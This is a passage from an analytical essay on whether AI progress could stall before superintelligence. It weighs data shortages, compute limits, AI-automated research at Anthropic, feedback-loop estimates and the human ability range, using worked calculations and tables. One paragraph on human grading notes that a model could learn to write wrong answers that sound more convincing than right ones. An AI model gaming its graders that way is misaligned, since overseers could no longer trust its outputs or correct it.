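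The model forecasts a slowdown, and the near-term timing comes from spending plans. The exact dates also depend heavily on the seven-month doubling time that METR measured for 2019 to 2025. The model assumes that computing power is the only limit on research, which rules out the possibility that AI researchers could speed up progress on the same chips. But it shows that a delay of many years doesn't require progress to stop. Even if computing power stopped growing, the second equation would let algorithms keep improving, though by a smaller percentage each year.

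### Ideas get harder to find

The exponent β comes from research on economic growth. Bloom and colleagues (2020) asked how much research it takes to sustain Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. As Genewein and colleagues report, it now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The formula behind this is simple:

research productivity = growth rate of the technology / number of researchers

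A doubling every two years is a growth rate of about 35% a year. If 18 times as many researchers produce the same 35%, research productivity has fallen to an eighteenth of what it was. Over roughly four decades, it halved about every ten years.

Chip density doubled about twenty times over those four decades, so each doubling raised the number of researchers needed for the next by about 15%. By one estimate the problem is much worse in AI. Dividing Whitfill and colleagues' second equation by A shows that algorithmic efficiency grows at a rate proportional to A^(−β) E^λ. With λ/β at 0.95, each doubling of efficiency slightly more than doubles the research input needed to keep that rate constant. They estimate that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, so research input would have to grow about 3.7-fold a year to sustain that. Both the ratio and the rate of improvement are uncertain. The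 ratio comes from data on a single company, OpenAI, and the 95% confidence interval for algorithmic progress runs from about twofold to 37-fold a year.

Chip makers kept Moore's law going for decades by hiring more researchers, so falling research productivity doesn't necessarily stop progress. Progress slows when research effort stops growing fast enough to compensate. Limits on chips and money therefore also determine when this slowdown begins, unless AI systems provide the extra effort themselves.

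### A missing ability

More text, chips and researchers would not help much if the method were wrong. Genewein and colleagues describe a fairly broad consensus that today's method isn't enough even for AGI. They list several missing pieces, such as the ability to keep learning after training and to make reliable decisions in changing situations. Most of the field is trying to add these to existing models. Critics think at least one of them needs a different approach, and until somebody finds it, progress could stall however much companies spend.

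Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, has argued since 2022 that deep learning is hitting a wall. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) says that scaling laws are only observed patterns, which can stop holding, and that they measure success at predicting words rather than comprehension. His main example is xAI's Grok 3, which used 15 times the computing power of Grok 2 but still made basic errors in mathematics and spelling. He thinks test-time compute will help for a while, mostly in mathematics and coding, where developers can generate large amounts of verified data.

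His examples are out of date. He pointed out that OpenAI did not yet have GPT-5, and the company has since reached GPT-6.2. But he was right that mathematics and coding would benefit most, and he was arguing against "pure scaling", which no leading laboratory now relies on. He hasn't changed his mind about how far there is to go. In September 2026, *AGI has arrived*, in the newspaper Expansión, reported that he disputed that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was AGI. His argument implies that the present approach will plateau at a level where systems are impressive but unreliable. Unreliability is a matter of degree, however, so the argument doesn't establish exactly where that plateau would be.

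Marcus recalls that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, ridiculed the idea of a wall in 2022. But LeCun is now one of the best-known critics of language models. *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (Alliancy, September 2026) quotes him calling them "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has long argued that to predict the results of its actions and plan, a system needs an internal model of how the physical world behaves, learned from video and other sensory data. If he is right, language models will stay below human level at anything that depends on such understanding. Robots' poor performance at household tasks fits his view. But Genewein and colleagues also report that AI runs constructed a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. This suggests that models can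 do advanced mathematics without that understanding. LeCun's wall would stop only one line of research, and the delay to superintelligence would depend on how soon his alternative or another one worked.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, links the shortage of text to the shortage of ideas. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* reports his remark that the world has reached "peak data", a claim it disputes. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called the years from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said that the field was returning to an age of research. He thinks the missing ability is generalisation, since models are much worse than people at applying what they have learned to new situations. He expected current methods to keep improving for a while and then level off. He estimated that a system able to learn as well as a person, and so to become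 superhuman, was five to twenty years away. Of these three critics, he comes closest to predicting a stall that starts soon and lasts for years, though the lower end of his range is still a fairly short delay.

Lambert, who writes the Interconnects blog, thinks Sutskever was early but broadly right about the return to research. In his October 2026 essay, he predicts rapid gains in engineering because so much of it is easy to measure. An agent can tell at once whether a change makes training faster or an answer cheaper. He thinks it reasonable to expect AI to automate pretraining research within two to three years, at least the work on architecture and data selection for the current kind of model. He also expects models to make many discoveries by connecting scientific fields whose researchers rarely meet. But he thinks that most near-term progress will come from running today's tools with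 more computing power, and that models may not gain economically valuable superhuman abilities outside mathematics and coding.

An earlier Interconnects post, *State of play of AI progress*, explains more clearly why he doubts that engineering gains lead to superintelligence. It describes AI research as messy work in which people examine data, build intuitions and run large experiments on a hunch. AI systems are good at improving a narrow score through trial and error, but he doubts that this would have led anyone to try training GPT-3. In his view, they lack the judgment to choose a new direction. METR's finding that models designed no useful evaluations supports him, though it covers only one kind of research judgment.

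Lambert's view does not imply that AI progress will stop or slow over the next few years. In the earlier post, he does expect "saturation" eventually, as computing power gets more expensive, but he gives no date. He suggests that an early sign would be AI companies using a shrinking share of their computing power for research and a growing share to serve customers. If more research were still producing rapid progress, he argues, they would have every reason to do the opposite.

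## The case that obstacles slow progress without stopping it

Tom Davidson accepts that AI developers are short of good data, but he still expects progress to speed up. In his Forethought essay, he looks for a shortage that could prevent an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems do AI research themselves and compress many years of progress into about one. He finds several that would slow the explosion, but he doesn't think any of them would stop progress from accelerating.

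### Quantity, quality and coverage

Davidson sorts data shortages into three kinds. A shortage of quantity means the developer has too few examples of a kind it already has, such as coding exercises of a given difficulty. A shortage of quality means the examples show the right skill but not at a high enough standard. To fix this, the developer would want, for example, an expert's step-by-step solutions to hard mathematical problems. A shortage of coverage means the data doesn't show the skill at all. For example, a developer might have thousands of finished financial models in Excel but no record of how anybody built one.

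He expects progress to go through three periods. In the first, scaling continues until AI systems match people at AI research. In the second, a software intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI software inside a data centre while the stock of chips grows only slowly. In the third, AI learns the thousands of specific jobs in the rest of the economy. The explosion begins at what he calls AI-human parity, when a company would make about as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. He thinks a company using both might then advance about ten times as fast as with people alone, because the two have different strengths.

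He isn't worried about the quantity of data during the explosion, because software progress consists of getting the same ability from less computation and less data, and researchers can run many experiments on the same dataset. He is less confident about the period before parity, when he thinks data shortages might cause a significant delay. Limits on the quantity and quality of data already reduce the gains from pretraining. If the skills that models learn through RL don't transfer well, developers may also have to create training data for most parts of AI research, perhaps by recording researchers' screens.

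Davidson says he hasn't focused on this earlier period, but it matters most for whether progress could stall near today's level, because today's systems haven't reached parity. His essay is a much stronger argument against a stall above parity than against one below it.

### Making data better than the best human work

The human-quality ceiling is the quality of the best data that developers can get from human experts and the things people have made. Below it, developers can improve data by filtering out bad web pages or paying experts to demonstrate their work. OpenAI's Project Mercury, for instance, reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for training. Neither method can raise the quality of data above the ceiling, because both copy what people already know or have built.

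Above the ceiling, AI systems have to construct the better data themselves. The first of two methods the Forethought essay describes is to think for longer. Suppose a model gives a mediocre answer in a minute and a good one in an hour. Its developer can train the next model to give the good answer in a minute, then let that model think for an hour to produce an even better one. Researchers call this iterated distillation and amplification. Genewein and colleagues point out that AlphaZero reached superhuman play in a similar way. Each version learned from the results of the previous version's search, while the underlying design stayed the same.

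The other way is to set problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers almost instantly, but recovering them from their product can take far longer. A developer can therefore set and mark problems that nobody involved could solve, and RL can train a model on its own successful attempts. Davidson says human experts already build RL environments that produce data above the ceiling.

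Both methods take more computation than copying, because the model uses a lot of it for each example and some of it produces nothing usable. Davidson therefore expects progress to slow when AI passes the ceiling. He adds that the effect may be small, because in many fields the data has been approaching the ceiling for some time and software progress may not have slowed there. This is only slightly reassuring, because a supply of expert knowledge can be almost as easy to draw on when it is nearly exhausted as when it was full, so the extra computation might be needed only after it has run out.

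### The paradigm tax

Davidson's other concession is a "paradigm tax": AI systems could match human researchers on existing techniques and then fall behind them on the techniques the AI systems invent. Today's models understand the Transformer, the design behind most language models, because they trained on millions of blog posts, tutorials and code files about it. The original paper alone would have taught them much less. When an AI system invents a successor to the Transformer, no such mass of writing will exist. Models need many more examples than people do, so a few AI-written papers won't teach them enough.

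Suppose a new technique makes training 40% more efficient, but the models are 20% less productive at research with it because they understand it poorly. The net effect is 1.4 × 0.8 = 1.12, a 12% gain. If they are 30% less productive, the net effect is 1.4 × 0.7 = 0.98, a 2% loss, and the company is better off without the technique. The lost productivity slows progress in both cases, because the company either gains less from the technique or gives it up.

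Because models need many examples to learn a new technique, AI companies can have models write a large and varied body of material about each one. That is expensive, and synthetic text often teaches models less well than human text. A model that could learn a new idea from a handful of examples, as a person can, would be a more lasting solution because it wouldn't need this extra material. Davidson treats sample efficiency as something AI researchers would improve during the intelligence explosion, while Ilya Sutskever and Andrew Ng see models' difficulty in learning and generalising as a reason to expect AGI to take longer.

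### Why an equal handicap doesn't prevent acceleration

Suppose that without these problems, three successive steps beyond AGI would take 12, 8 and 5 months. Davidson thinks the lack of human data makes each step harder by about the same proportion. If each takes 50% longer, the steps last 18, 12 and 7.5 months. The total rises from 25 months to 37.5, but each step is still shorter than the one before.

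The reason is that an equal handicap cancels out. If h is the factor by which every step lengthens, and T₁ and T₂ are the original lengths of two successive steps, then

hT₂ / hT₁ = T₂ / T₁

However, this argument assumes that the steps were already getting shorter. Davidson claims only that someone who expected acceleration before thinking about data should still expect it afterwards. If the original steps had taken 12, 14 and 17 months, they would still get longer with the same handicap.

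It also depends on the handicap staying equal. The table shows what happens if it doesn't.

| Handicap | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 8 | 5 | 25 |
| Every step takes 1.5 times as long | 18 | 12 | 7.5 | 37.5 |
| Six months added to every step | 18 | 14 | 11 | 43 |
| Factor grows by half each time (1.5, 2.25, 3.4) | 18 | 18 | 16.9 | 52.9 |
| Factor doubles each time (1.5, 3, 6) | 18 | 24 | 30 | 72 |

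A fixed six-month delay in each step, such as the wait for a physical experiment, still allows acceleration, but no step can take less than six months. If an obstacle instead multiplies the length of each step, and that factor grows by half each time, it roughly cancels the acceleration. If the factor doubles each time, progress slows down. In general, progress keeps accelerating only while the factor grows more slowly than the original steps shrink.

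Davidson expects the handicap to be equal at every level above the ceiling because human data is equally lacking at all of them. That is plausible for the missing data, but less so for checking, which could get harder as models work on questions that no person can judge. Tom Reed, the former GovAI researcher, told Transformer that even a very good automated researcher would probably do less well at inventing new paradigms. If later steps depend more on new paradigms, the handicap grows. But it could also shrink, because better models can write better training material and a more efficient way of learning would help with every later technique.

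Davidson would be surprised if data shortages more than doubled the length of the explosion. In the example, that limit would keep the total under 50 months and rule out the last two rows. This is a judgement, since nobody has yet run AI research above the human-quality ceiling for long enough to measure a trend.

An equal handicap can't last forever, because the acceleration can't continue forever. If every step took two-thirds as long as the one before, starting from 12 months, infinitely many steps would fit into 36 months, or 54 months with the handicap. Genewein and colleagues note that in finite natural systems, frictions end such growth long before that point and produce an S-shaped curve. The dispute is over whether the acceleration would stop before AI reached superintelligence.

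Even in the worst row of the table, progress slows but AI still completes all three steps in six years. Progress would stop only if one of the steps were impossible with any method that developers knew or could afford.

### From AI research to other work

An AI system that is superhuman at AI research might still know little about running a hospital or a factory. But Davidson argues in the Forethought essay that learning methods transfer between fields much better than trained models do. A network trained to play chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's training method worked for both games. Similarly, evolution shaped human learning for life on the savanna, yet people use the same ability to learn string theory. Unlike evolution, AI companies could also deliberately test whether a method transfers and revise it if it doesn't.

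Davidson lists several ways AI might come to learn from as few examples as a person needs: better training from scratch, better learning from material in a model's prompt, synthetic data, and an entirely new approach. He is unsure whether better training from scratch will be enough, but expects some combination to work. The remaining data would then be quick to collect. If a thousand people in some job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, they would produce over 300 years of experience. Companies might refuse to share what makes them special, though Davidson thinks many would agree if the resulting system worked only for them. He guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the intelligence explosion.

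The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, by contrast, thinks models will need "mind-stretching amounts" of expert demonstrations in every field, according to Transformer. Other sceptics see a circular problem with synthetic data, because models can't simulate a messy workplace accurately until they understand it, and they can't understand it without data from it. AlphaZero isn't a counterexample, because chess and Go have exact rules. The human example is better evidence, but it shows only that a transferable method can exist, not how long it would take to find.

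According to the same article, the two sides disagree much more about when AI will transform the world than about whether it will. One side expects the transformation to start within months of AI automating its own research, while the other expects the necessary advances to take perhaps five years, twenty, or longer. If they take twenty years or more, superintelligence would be a long way off even if progress never stopped.

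### AI systems that do the research

A second reason to expect obstacles to be overcome is that AI systems could do the necessary research. A shortage of text, for example, becomes less serious if a model can find a way to learn from less of it. How much of this research AI can do now depends on what one counts. Anthropic says that Claude matches or outperforms skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain when it has to choose goals. OpenAI estimates that its agents complete between a third and a half of research tasks lasting a few hours, but this doesn't measure the value of the results. The company's more demanding target, for March 2028, is an AI researcher able to advance deep learning and alignment.

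According to The Indian Express, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model said in informal polls and interviews that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and question framing, and noted that people find it difficult to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

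Even if the staff are right, the company as a whole may not be moving 12 times as fast. Suppose half the time needed for a research result goes on work that AI makes 12 times faster, while the other half goes on waiting for experiments to run. The whole project then gets faster by a factor of

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.85

With instant help it could only reach 2, because the wait wouldn't change.

In August, Anthropic publicly estimated that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, whose central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR, which read the private version, calculated from one of its indicators that research was going 1.97 times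 as fast.

METR then made its own assessment, working with Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and holding about fifteen interviews. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) puts the company's progress on well-specified tasks at around twice its earlier rate. On the main measure, an index that combines many benchmark scores, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It guesses that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, which would mean that AI alone raised the pace about 1.7-fold. METR also saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress.

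The estimate is less solid than the interval suggests. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across different analyses and falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The earlier scores may have understated Anthropic's progress, which would exaggerate the later gain. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, add that the acceleration may not extend to messy tasks that are hard to grade. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

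METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July. According to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

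These findings make it unlikely that progress on well-specified tasks had stalled at Anthropic by October 2026. They are much weaker evidence that AI could get past an obstacle that requires a new idea, because Claude is still worst at choosing what to work on.

### Whether the loop sustains itself

A doubled pace doesn't imply that the pace will keep doubling. The equation that Whitfill and colleagues use for algorithmic progress shows what that would take. Replace the computing power for experiments, E, with research effort from AI systems, and suppose that this effort grows in proportion to the efficiency of the software, A, because better software lets the same chips do more research. Then

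growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

The ratio λ/β compares the benefit of extra research effort with the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If it is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come faster. If it is below 1, each improvement still helps, but progress gradually slows unless people or new chips add more effort.

This ratio plays the same role as a parameter that Davidson calls r. If r is 1.4, each doubling of efficiency raises the effort needed to keep up the pace by a factor of 2^(1/1.4), or 1.64, while the supply of AI effort doubles, so progress accelerates. If r is 0.7, the effort needed rises 2.7-fold while the supply doubles, so progress slows. The estimate of 0.95 from Whitfill and colleagues is very close to the dividing line of 1, but it describes experimental computing power at a single company, so AI research as a whole could be on either side.

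Davidson acknowledges that r might be too low because some new algorithms bring large gains only when developers also train bigger models on more data. If algorithms would improve half as fast with training compute held constant, r would halve, and he says in the Forethought essay that this "could very plausibly block" a software intelligence explosion. He counts this as a shortage of computing power, so it doesn't contradict his conclusion about data, but it could still delay superintelligence.

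Ramez Naam thinks that the feedback is far too weak. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop would need to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. One simple way to picture this is to suppose that every gain in AI leads to a follow-on gain a tenth to a fifth as large, which leads to a smaller one in turn. The total is then

1 + s + s² + s³ + … = 1 / (1 − s)

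where s is the size of each follow-on gain relative to the one before. With s at 0.1 the total is 1.11, and with s at 0.2 it is 1.25. Self-improvement would add 11% to 25% to progress from other causes and then fade. Only when s reached 1 would the gains keep going by themselves.

Naam also argues that developers may need better AI just to maintain the present pace, with AI's help mostly offsetting the growing difficulty of the research. In September he saw no sign of acceleration, but METR's November assessment weakens that judgement, at least for Anthropic. His main estimate could still be right, because it concerns whether each gain will produce another at least as large, while METR measured a speed-up that had already happened.

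Reactions to METR's assessment differed on how much had changed. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without people, less than a year away. This extrapolation assumes that the remaining work resembles the work AI already does well. If the remaining work consists mainly of choosing goals, it could take much longer to automate than the earlier work.

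Naam still expects progress to be extremely fast by the standards of nearly any other technology, not to hit a wall. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, argues more broadly that the best sceptical arguments challenge the expected speed and scale of AI progress but not its direction. Weak feedback would matter, however, if progress hit a wall for some other reason, because people would then have to do most of the work of finding a way past it.

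### The counters in DeepMind's list

Genewein and colleagues consider obstacles well beyond data. For most of them they also describe something that developers could try in response.

| Obstacle | Possible counter | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Good human text runs out | Simulations, interactive environments, and training on the results of a model's own searches | Training on model-made data can degrade today's systems, and more capable ones might have the same problem |
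| Computing power becomes too costly | Sparse models and more efficient algorithms | Whether money, technology and natural resources can grow for long enough |
| Models lack memory, continual learning or a reliable grasp of their environment | Additions to the current design, or a completely new design | New designs are almost impossible to predict |
| A single system is too limited | Groups of specialised agents | Whether copies of one model gain much from working together |
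| Human researchers can't keep up | AI systems that do AI research | Whether self-improvement takes off, fades quickly or does something in between |

These approaches can proceed in parallel, and progress on one can help another. Genewein and colleagues expect that if scaling reached a ceiling, researchers would look harder for new designs. An obstacle that blocks one approach therefore need not stop progress. If four approaches each had a 50% chance of failing, and the failures were independent, the chance that all four failed would be 0.5⁴, or about 6%. But the failures wouldn't be fully independent. All four approaches need chips, for example, so a severe shortage could hold them all back at once. If a single shared cause determined whether they failed, the chance that all four failed would be 50%.

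The counters also differ in how well developers have tested them. Sparse models already save computation in practice, but nobody has yet found a completely new design. The proposed way past the abstraction barrier, learning through interaction with the physical world, is also largely untested.

Genewein and colleagues call it an open research question whether the obstacles will have a negligible or a substantial effect. They suggest tracking how much AI research is done by AI systems and how much this speeds up progress. They write that effective compute might grow a thousandfold by the end of the decade without meeting a major obstacle, but that it "may equally be the case" that the current approach reaches its natural limits by then.

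## Whether the present level is an arbitrary place for a wall

Most of the obstacles described so far could stop progress at almost any level of ability. A common objection is that it would be a remarkable coincidence if one of them stopped it near today's level. This objection is compatible with there being a wall somewhere, since it concerns only the second number in the product from the first section, the probability that a wall is near the present level, given that there is one.

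### Humanville Station

Possible levels of ability range from none at all to the most that physics allows. Humans occupy a short stretch of that range, and no known law of physics or computation singles that stretch out. If a wall is equally likely to be anywhere in the range, and the human stretch makes up 2% of it, the chance of a wall there is 2%. Anyone who thinks the chance is much higher needs a reason why the wall's location would be related to human ability.

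In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) compares AI progress to a train journey on which superhuman intelligence is the next stop, a short distance after human-level intelligence. He writes that the train "might not pause or even decelerate at Humanville Station" and will probably go straight through. In a later talk, excerpted in CSER's *Nick Bostrom TED talk*, he imagines that AI takes many years of hard work to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach that of a chimpanzee, and more again to reach that of a "village idiot", but then passes the physicist Edward Witten "a few moments later".

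Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, was already showing audiences a similar picture in 2006. In Read the Sequences' *My Childhood Role Model*, he points out that Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. Their brain designs are almost identical, and both are far from a chimpanzee's. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the picture, he told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be "way off on the right", but Yudkowsky reserves that end of the line for things like a planet-sized computer.

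He also gives a reason to expect that intelligence could go far beyond Einstein's. People evolved to hunt and to argue over the meat, not to do science, and they need their full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. If Anyone Builds It's *But won’t we run out of data*, an online supplement to a book that Yudkowsky co-wrote, adds that a human being runs on about 100 watts. This proves only that human-level intelligence is possible on so little power, but a 100-megawatt data centre uses a million times as much, and it would be surprising if no arrangement of its hardware could do better than evolution did. The supplement still allows that AI techniques could hit "some sort of wall" before superintelligence.

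Bostrom and Yudkowsky drew these pictures before anyone had built a large language model, mainly to argue that AI would pass through the human range quickly. The pictures support an argument against a wall near human level only if we also assume that the wall's position is unrelated to human ability.

The size of the human range also depends on what the line measures. Yudkowsky measures differences in brain design. AI Impacts, a project that studies the history and future of AI progress, argues in *The range of human intelligence* that such differences reveal little about how hard it is to build a more capable machine. A brain-dead person's brain often has much the same architecture as a healthy one, but an AI system at the first level wouldn't necessarily be close to the second. People differ enormously in performance. One year, a third of entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics competition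 for university students, scored zero, while someone scored 100. *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that the median practitioner of many skills is much closer to a beginner than to the best in the world.

Scott Alexander takes this idea furthest in the Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017). He imagines a scale on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. A project that reached 20 in five years and kept gaining four points a year would then take 37.5 years to get from the village idiot to Einstein. Alexander finds it shocking that people could differ so much, but he has trouble thinking of another explanation for AI's slow progress through the human range in games.

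If the human range is that wide, a randomly placed wall could easily fall inside it. This weakens the objection to a wall somewhere in the range much more than the objection to a wall at one particular point, such as models' present level.

### Data and grades from people

The main reply to the objection is that the wall's position isn't arbitrary for today's systems, because so much of their training data comes from people. A model that learns mainly by imitating people should level off near human ability, even if much higher ability is possible.

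Human grading could have a similar effect. Suppose a model gives two answers to a question, one of them really better, and a person picks the better one with probability p. If the chosen answer scores +1 and the other −1, the better answer gets an average score of 2p − 1. That is 0.8 when the grader is right 90% of the time, 0.2 when the grader is right 60% of the time, and zero when the grader is guessing. To find out with a given confidence which answer graders favour, a developer needs a number of comparisons roughly proportional to

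p(1 − p) / (p − 0.5)²

If p falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the developer needs about 43 times as many comparisons, and at 0.55 about 176 times as many. Progress would therefore slow well before it reached the limit of what graders can judge. If the model learned to write wrong answers that sounded more convincing than right ones, p would fall below 0.5 and training would make the model worse.

This is a good reply, and it makes a wall near human level much less of a coincidence. But it applies only to the extent that a system depends on human data or human grades. When a program checks the answers reliably, p stays close to 1 however good the model becomes. It is also no reason to expect a shortage of chips or money to stop progress at human level in particular. And "near human level" can refer to several levels of ability, which may be far apart.

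### Four places that "here" could mean

Notes for an online *Superintelligence Reading Group* on Bostrom's book warn that "human-level" doesn't specify which people or which skills. A machine at least as good as a person at every mental skill would be much better at many of them, so the first such machine might seem "very super-human". People who expect a wall "here" could mean at least four different places.

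| Place | Reason to expect a wall there | Where models are in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The average author | Pretraining rewards a model for reproducing common answers, right or wrong | Well above it in mathematics and coding |
| The best expert in each field | Experts' work is the best data that people can supply | Above it in parts of mathematics, below it in research judgment |
| The limit of what people can check | Graders can't reward an improvement they don't recognise | Hard to say, and different in each field |
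| The level of models in late 2026 | No direct reason | At it, by definition |

AI models have already passed the level of the average author in some fields. The average person who writes about mathematics online could not have contributed anything to a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Filtering and fine-tuning take models past this level, so the argument that they will stall there fits a raw pretrained model much better than a finished product.

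Davidson's human-quality ceiling would put the wall at the level of the best human expert. A wall there would still allow large gains, because today's models are so uneven. Suppose that the best expert in each field scores 100, and that a model scores 120 in mathematics, 100 in coding, 40 in research judgment and 20 in housework, for an average of 70. If the wall stopped all progress above 100, the two weak scores could still rise to 100 and bring the average to 105. The model would then be at least as good as the best expert in all four fields, which is very different from what exists now. Alexander describes a similar unevenness in the self-driving cars of 2017. He thought they were already better than people at things like split-second reactions but worse at coping with ice or animals on the road, so their overall performance fell within the human range.

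People can often recognise a better answer than they could have produced, so the limit of what they can check is usually above what the best expert can produce. Better tools raise this limit. Reading the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof at 1,000 lines a day would take a person about 47 years, but a program can check every line. People then have to check only that the theorem is stated correctly and that the program is sound. No comparable program exists for judging a philosophical argument or a research plan. A wall caused by weak checking could therefore be close to today's level in philosophy and research planning but far above it in mathematics.

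None of these three places is the level of models in late 2026. The arguments about inputs come closer, but they point to a date, such as the year when the available text runs out. How capable models are on that date depends on how much algorithms have improved by then. If researchers had found today's methods two years earlier, models would have been more capable when the same shortages arrived. Most of these arguments also imply a slowdown rather than a wall.

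Critics who think that models are missing an ability could claim that today's models are already about as good as they can get without it, which would put the wall at the present level. That claim needs evidence that models have stopped improving, because models have always had the weakness these critics describe and have improved a great deal anyway. Even Sutskever expected current methods to keep improving for a while. A wall at the present level is still possible, but anyone arguing for one has to show either that today's models are close to one of the other possible places for a wall in the fields that matter, or that a shortage happens to arrive now.

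### How much the reply changes the odds

A simple calculation shows how the objection and the reply combine. Suppose there is a wall somewhere in the next twelve tenfold increases in effective compute. Give 60% to a wall of unknown cause, spread evenly over all twelve, and 40% to a ceiling caused by human data, spread evenly over the next two. The chance of meeting a wall in the first tenfold increase is then

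0.6/12 + 0.4/2 = 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25

Without the data ceiling, the probability would be 1/12, or about 8%, so including the ceiling triples it to 25%. The numbers are illustrative, but it would be hard to get far above 25% without putting more weight on the data ceiling or claiming to know more precisely where it is.

If the first tenfold increase brings no wall, 75% of the original probability is left. The data ceiling accounts for 20 points of that, so its share falls from 40% to 20/75, or about 27%. It doesn't fall further because this outcome had a 50% chance under the data-ceiling view and a 92% chance under the other, so it is only moderate evidence against a data ceiling.

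If the first step has no wall, the chance of a wall in the second rises from 25% to 33%, because a data ceiling that wasn't in the first step must be in the second. If the second step has no wall either, that rules out this version of the data ceiling, and the chance of a wall in the third step drops to 10%.

If the data ceiling starts with weight w, the chance of a wall in the first step is (1 + 5w)/12. If that step has no wall, the weight becomes 6w/(11 − 5w).

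| Starting weight on a data ceiling | Wall in the first step | Wall in the first two steps | Data ceiling's share after a clear first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8% | 17% | 0% |
| 20% | 17% | 33% | 12% |
| 40% | 25% | 50% | 27% |
| 60% | 33% | 67% | 45% |
| 80% | 42% | 83% | 69% |

Somebody who starts at 80% is still at 69% after one clear step, while somebody who starts at 20% drops to 12%. At the tenfold annual growth that Genewein and colleagues estimate, a step takes about a year, so two reasonable people could still disagree after a year of rapid progress. Two such years would settle their disagreement, but only because the example places the data ceiling within two steps. If the ceiling's 40% probability were spread over four steps instead, the chance of a wall in the first step would be 15%, and a clear first step would lower the probability of the data ceiling only to 35%. Somebody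 who never says how far away the ceiling might be can keep believing in it for much longer.

All these figures also apply only if there is a wall. The first section's example used a 60% chance of a wall, so the chance of meeting one in the first step is 0.6 × 0.25, or 15%. If the first step has no wall, the chance that there is one anywhere in the twelve steps falls from 60% to about 53%, and the chance of a data ceiling falls from 24% to about 14%.

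### How long machines took to cross the human range

In some skills, AI took decades to cross the range of human ability, whereas Bostrom pictures a train that passes from village idiot to genius in moments. Katja Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, reports that chess programs took about four decades to go from beating beginners to beating the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Backgammon took about two decades. AI Impacts, where Grace works, has since collected more cases.

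| Task | Stretch of the human range | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | 49 years |
| Checkers | Respectable amateur to world class | 40 years |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | 20 years |
| Backgammon | Most of the human range | 20 years |
| Classifying images (ImageNet) | Untrained person to trained person | 3 years |

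Even the famous jump in Go followed a long period of fairly gradual improvement, as the Slate Star Codex post notes. In September 2015 no program had ever beaten a professional in an even game, and six months later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, four games to one.

These cases are evidence against the idea that the human range is tiny, at least for performance at games, but they are not evidence of a wall, because the programs kept improving. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives ratings on the Elo scale, where a beginner has about 800 points and the highest human rating ever is 2,882. The best program had about 800 in 1957, 2,902 in 2006 and 3,558 in 2020. The 1957 figure is shaky, since AI Impacts couldn't trace its source. On these figures, programs gained an average of 43 points a year within the human range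 and 47 points a year above it, so on average their progress didn't slow after they passed the best human player.

Progress at that speed can still look like a plateau from close up. A player who is d points stronger than an opponent should score, on average,

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, counting a draw as half a point. With d at 43, this is 0.56, so each year's program would have scored only slightly better than even against the one from the year before. After fourteen years above the human range, the gap between the best program and the best human rating was 676 points, and the formula gives the human about 2% of the points. An observer who followed computer chess for a year or two in the 1980s could have concluded that it had stalled near the level of a good club player.

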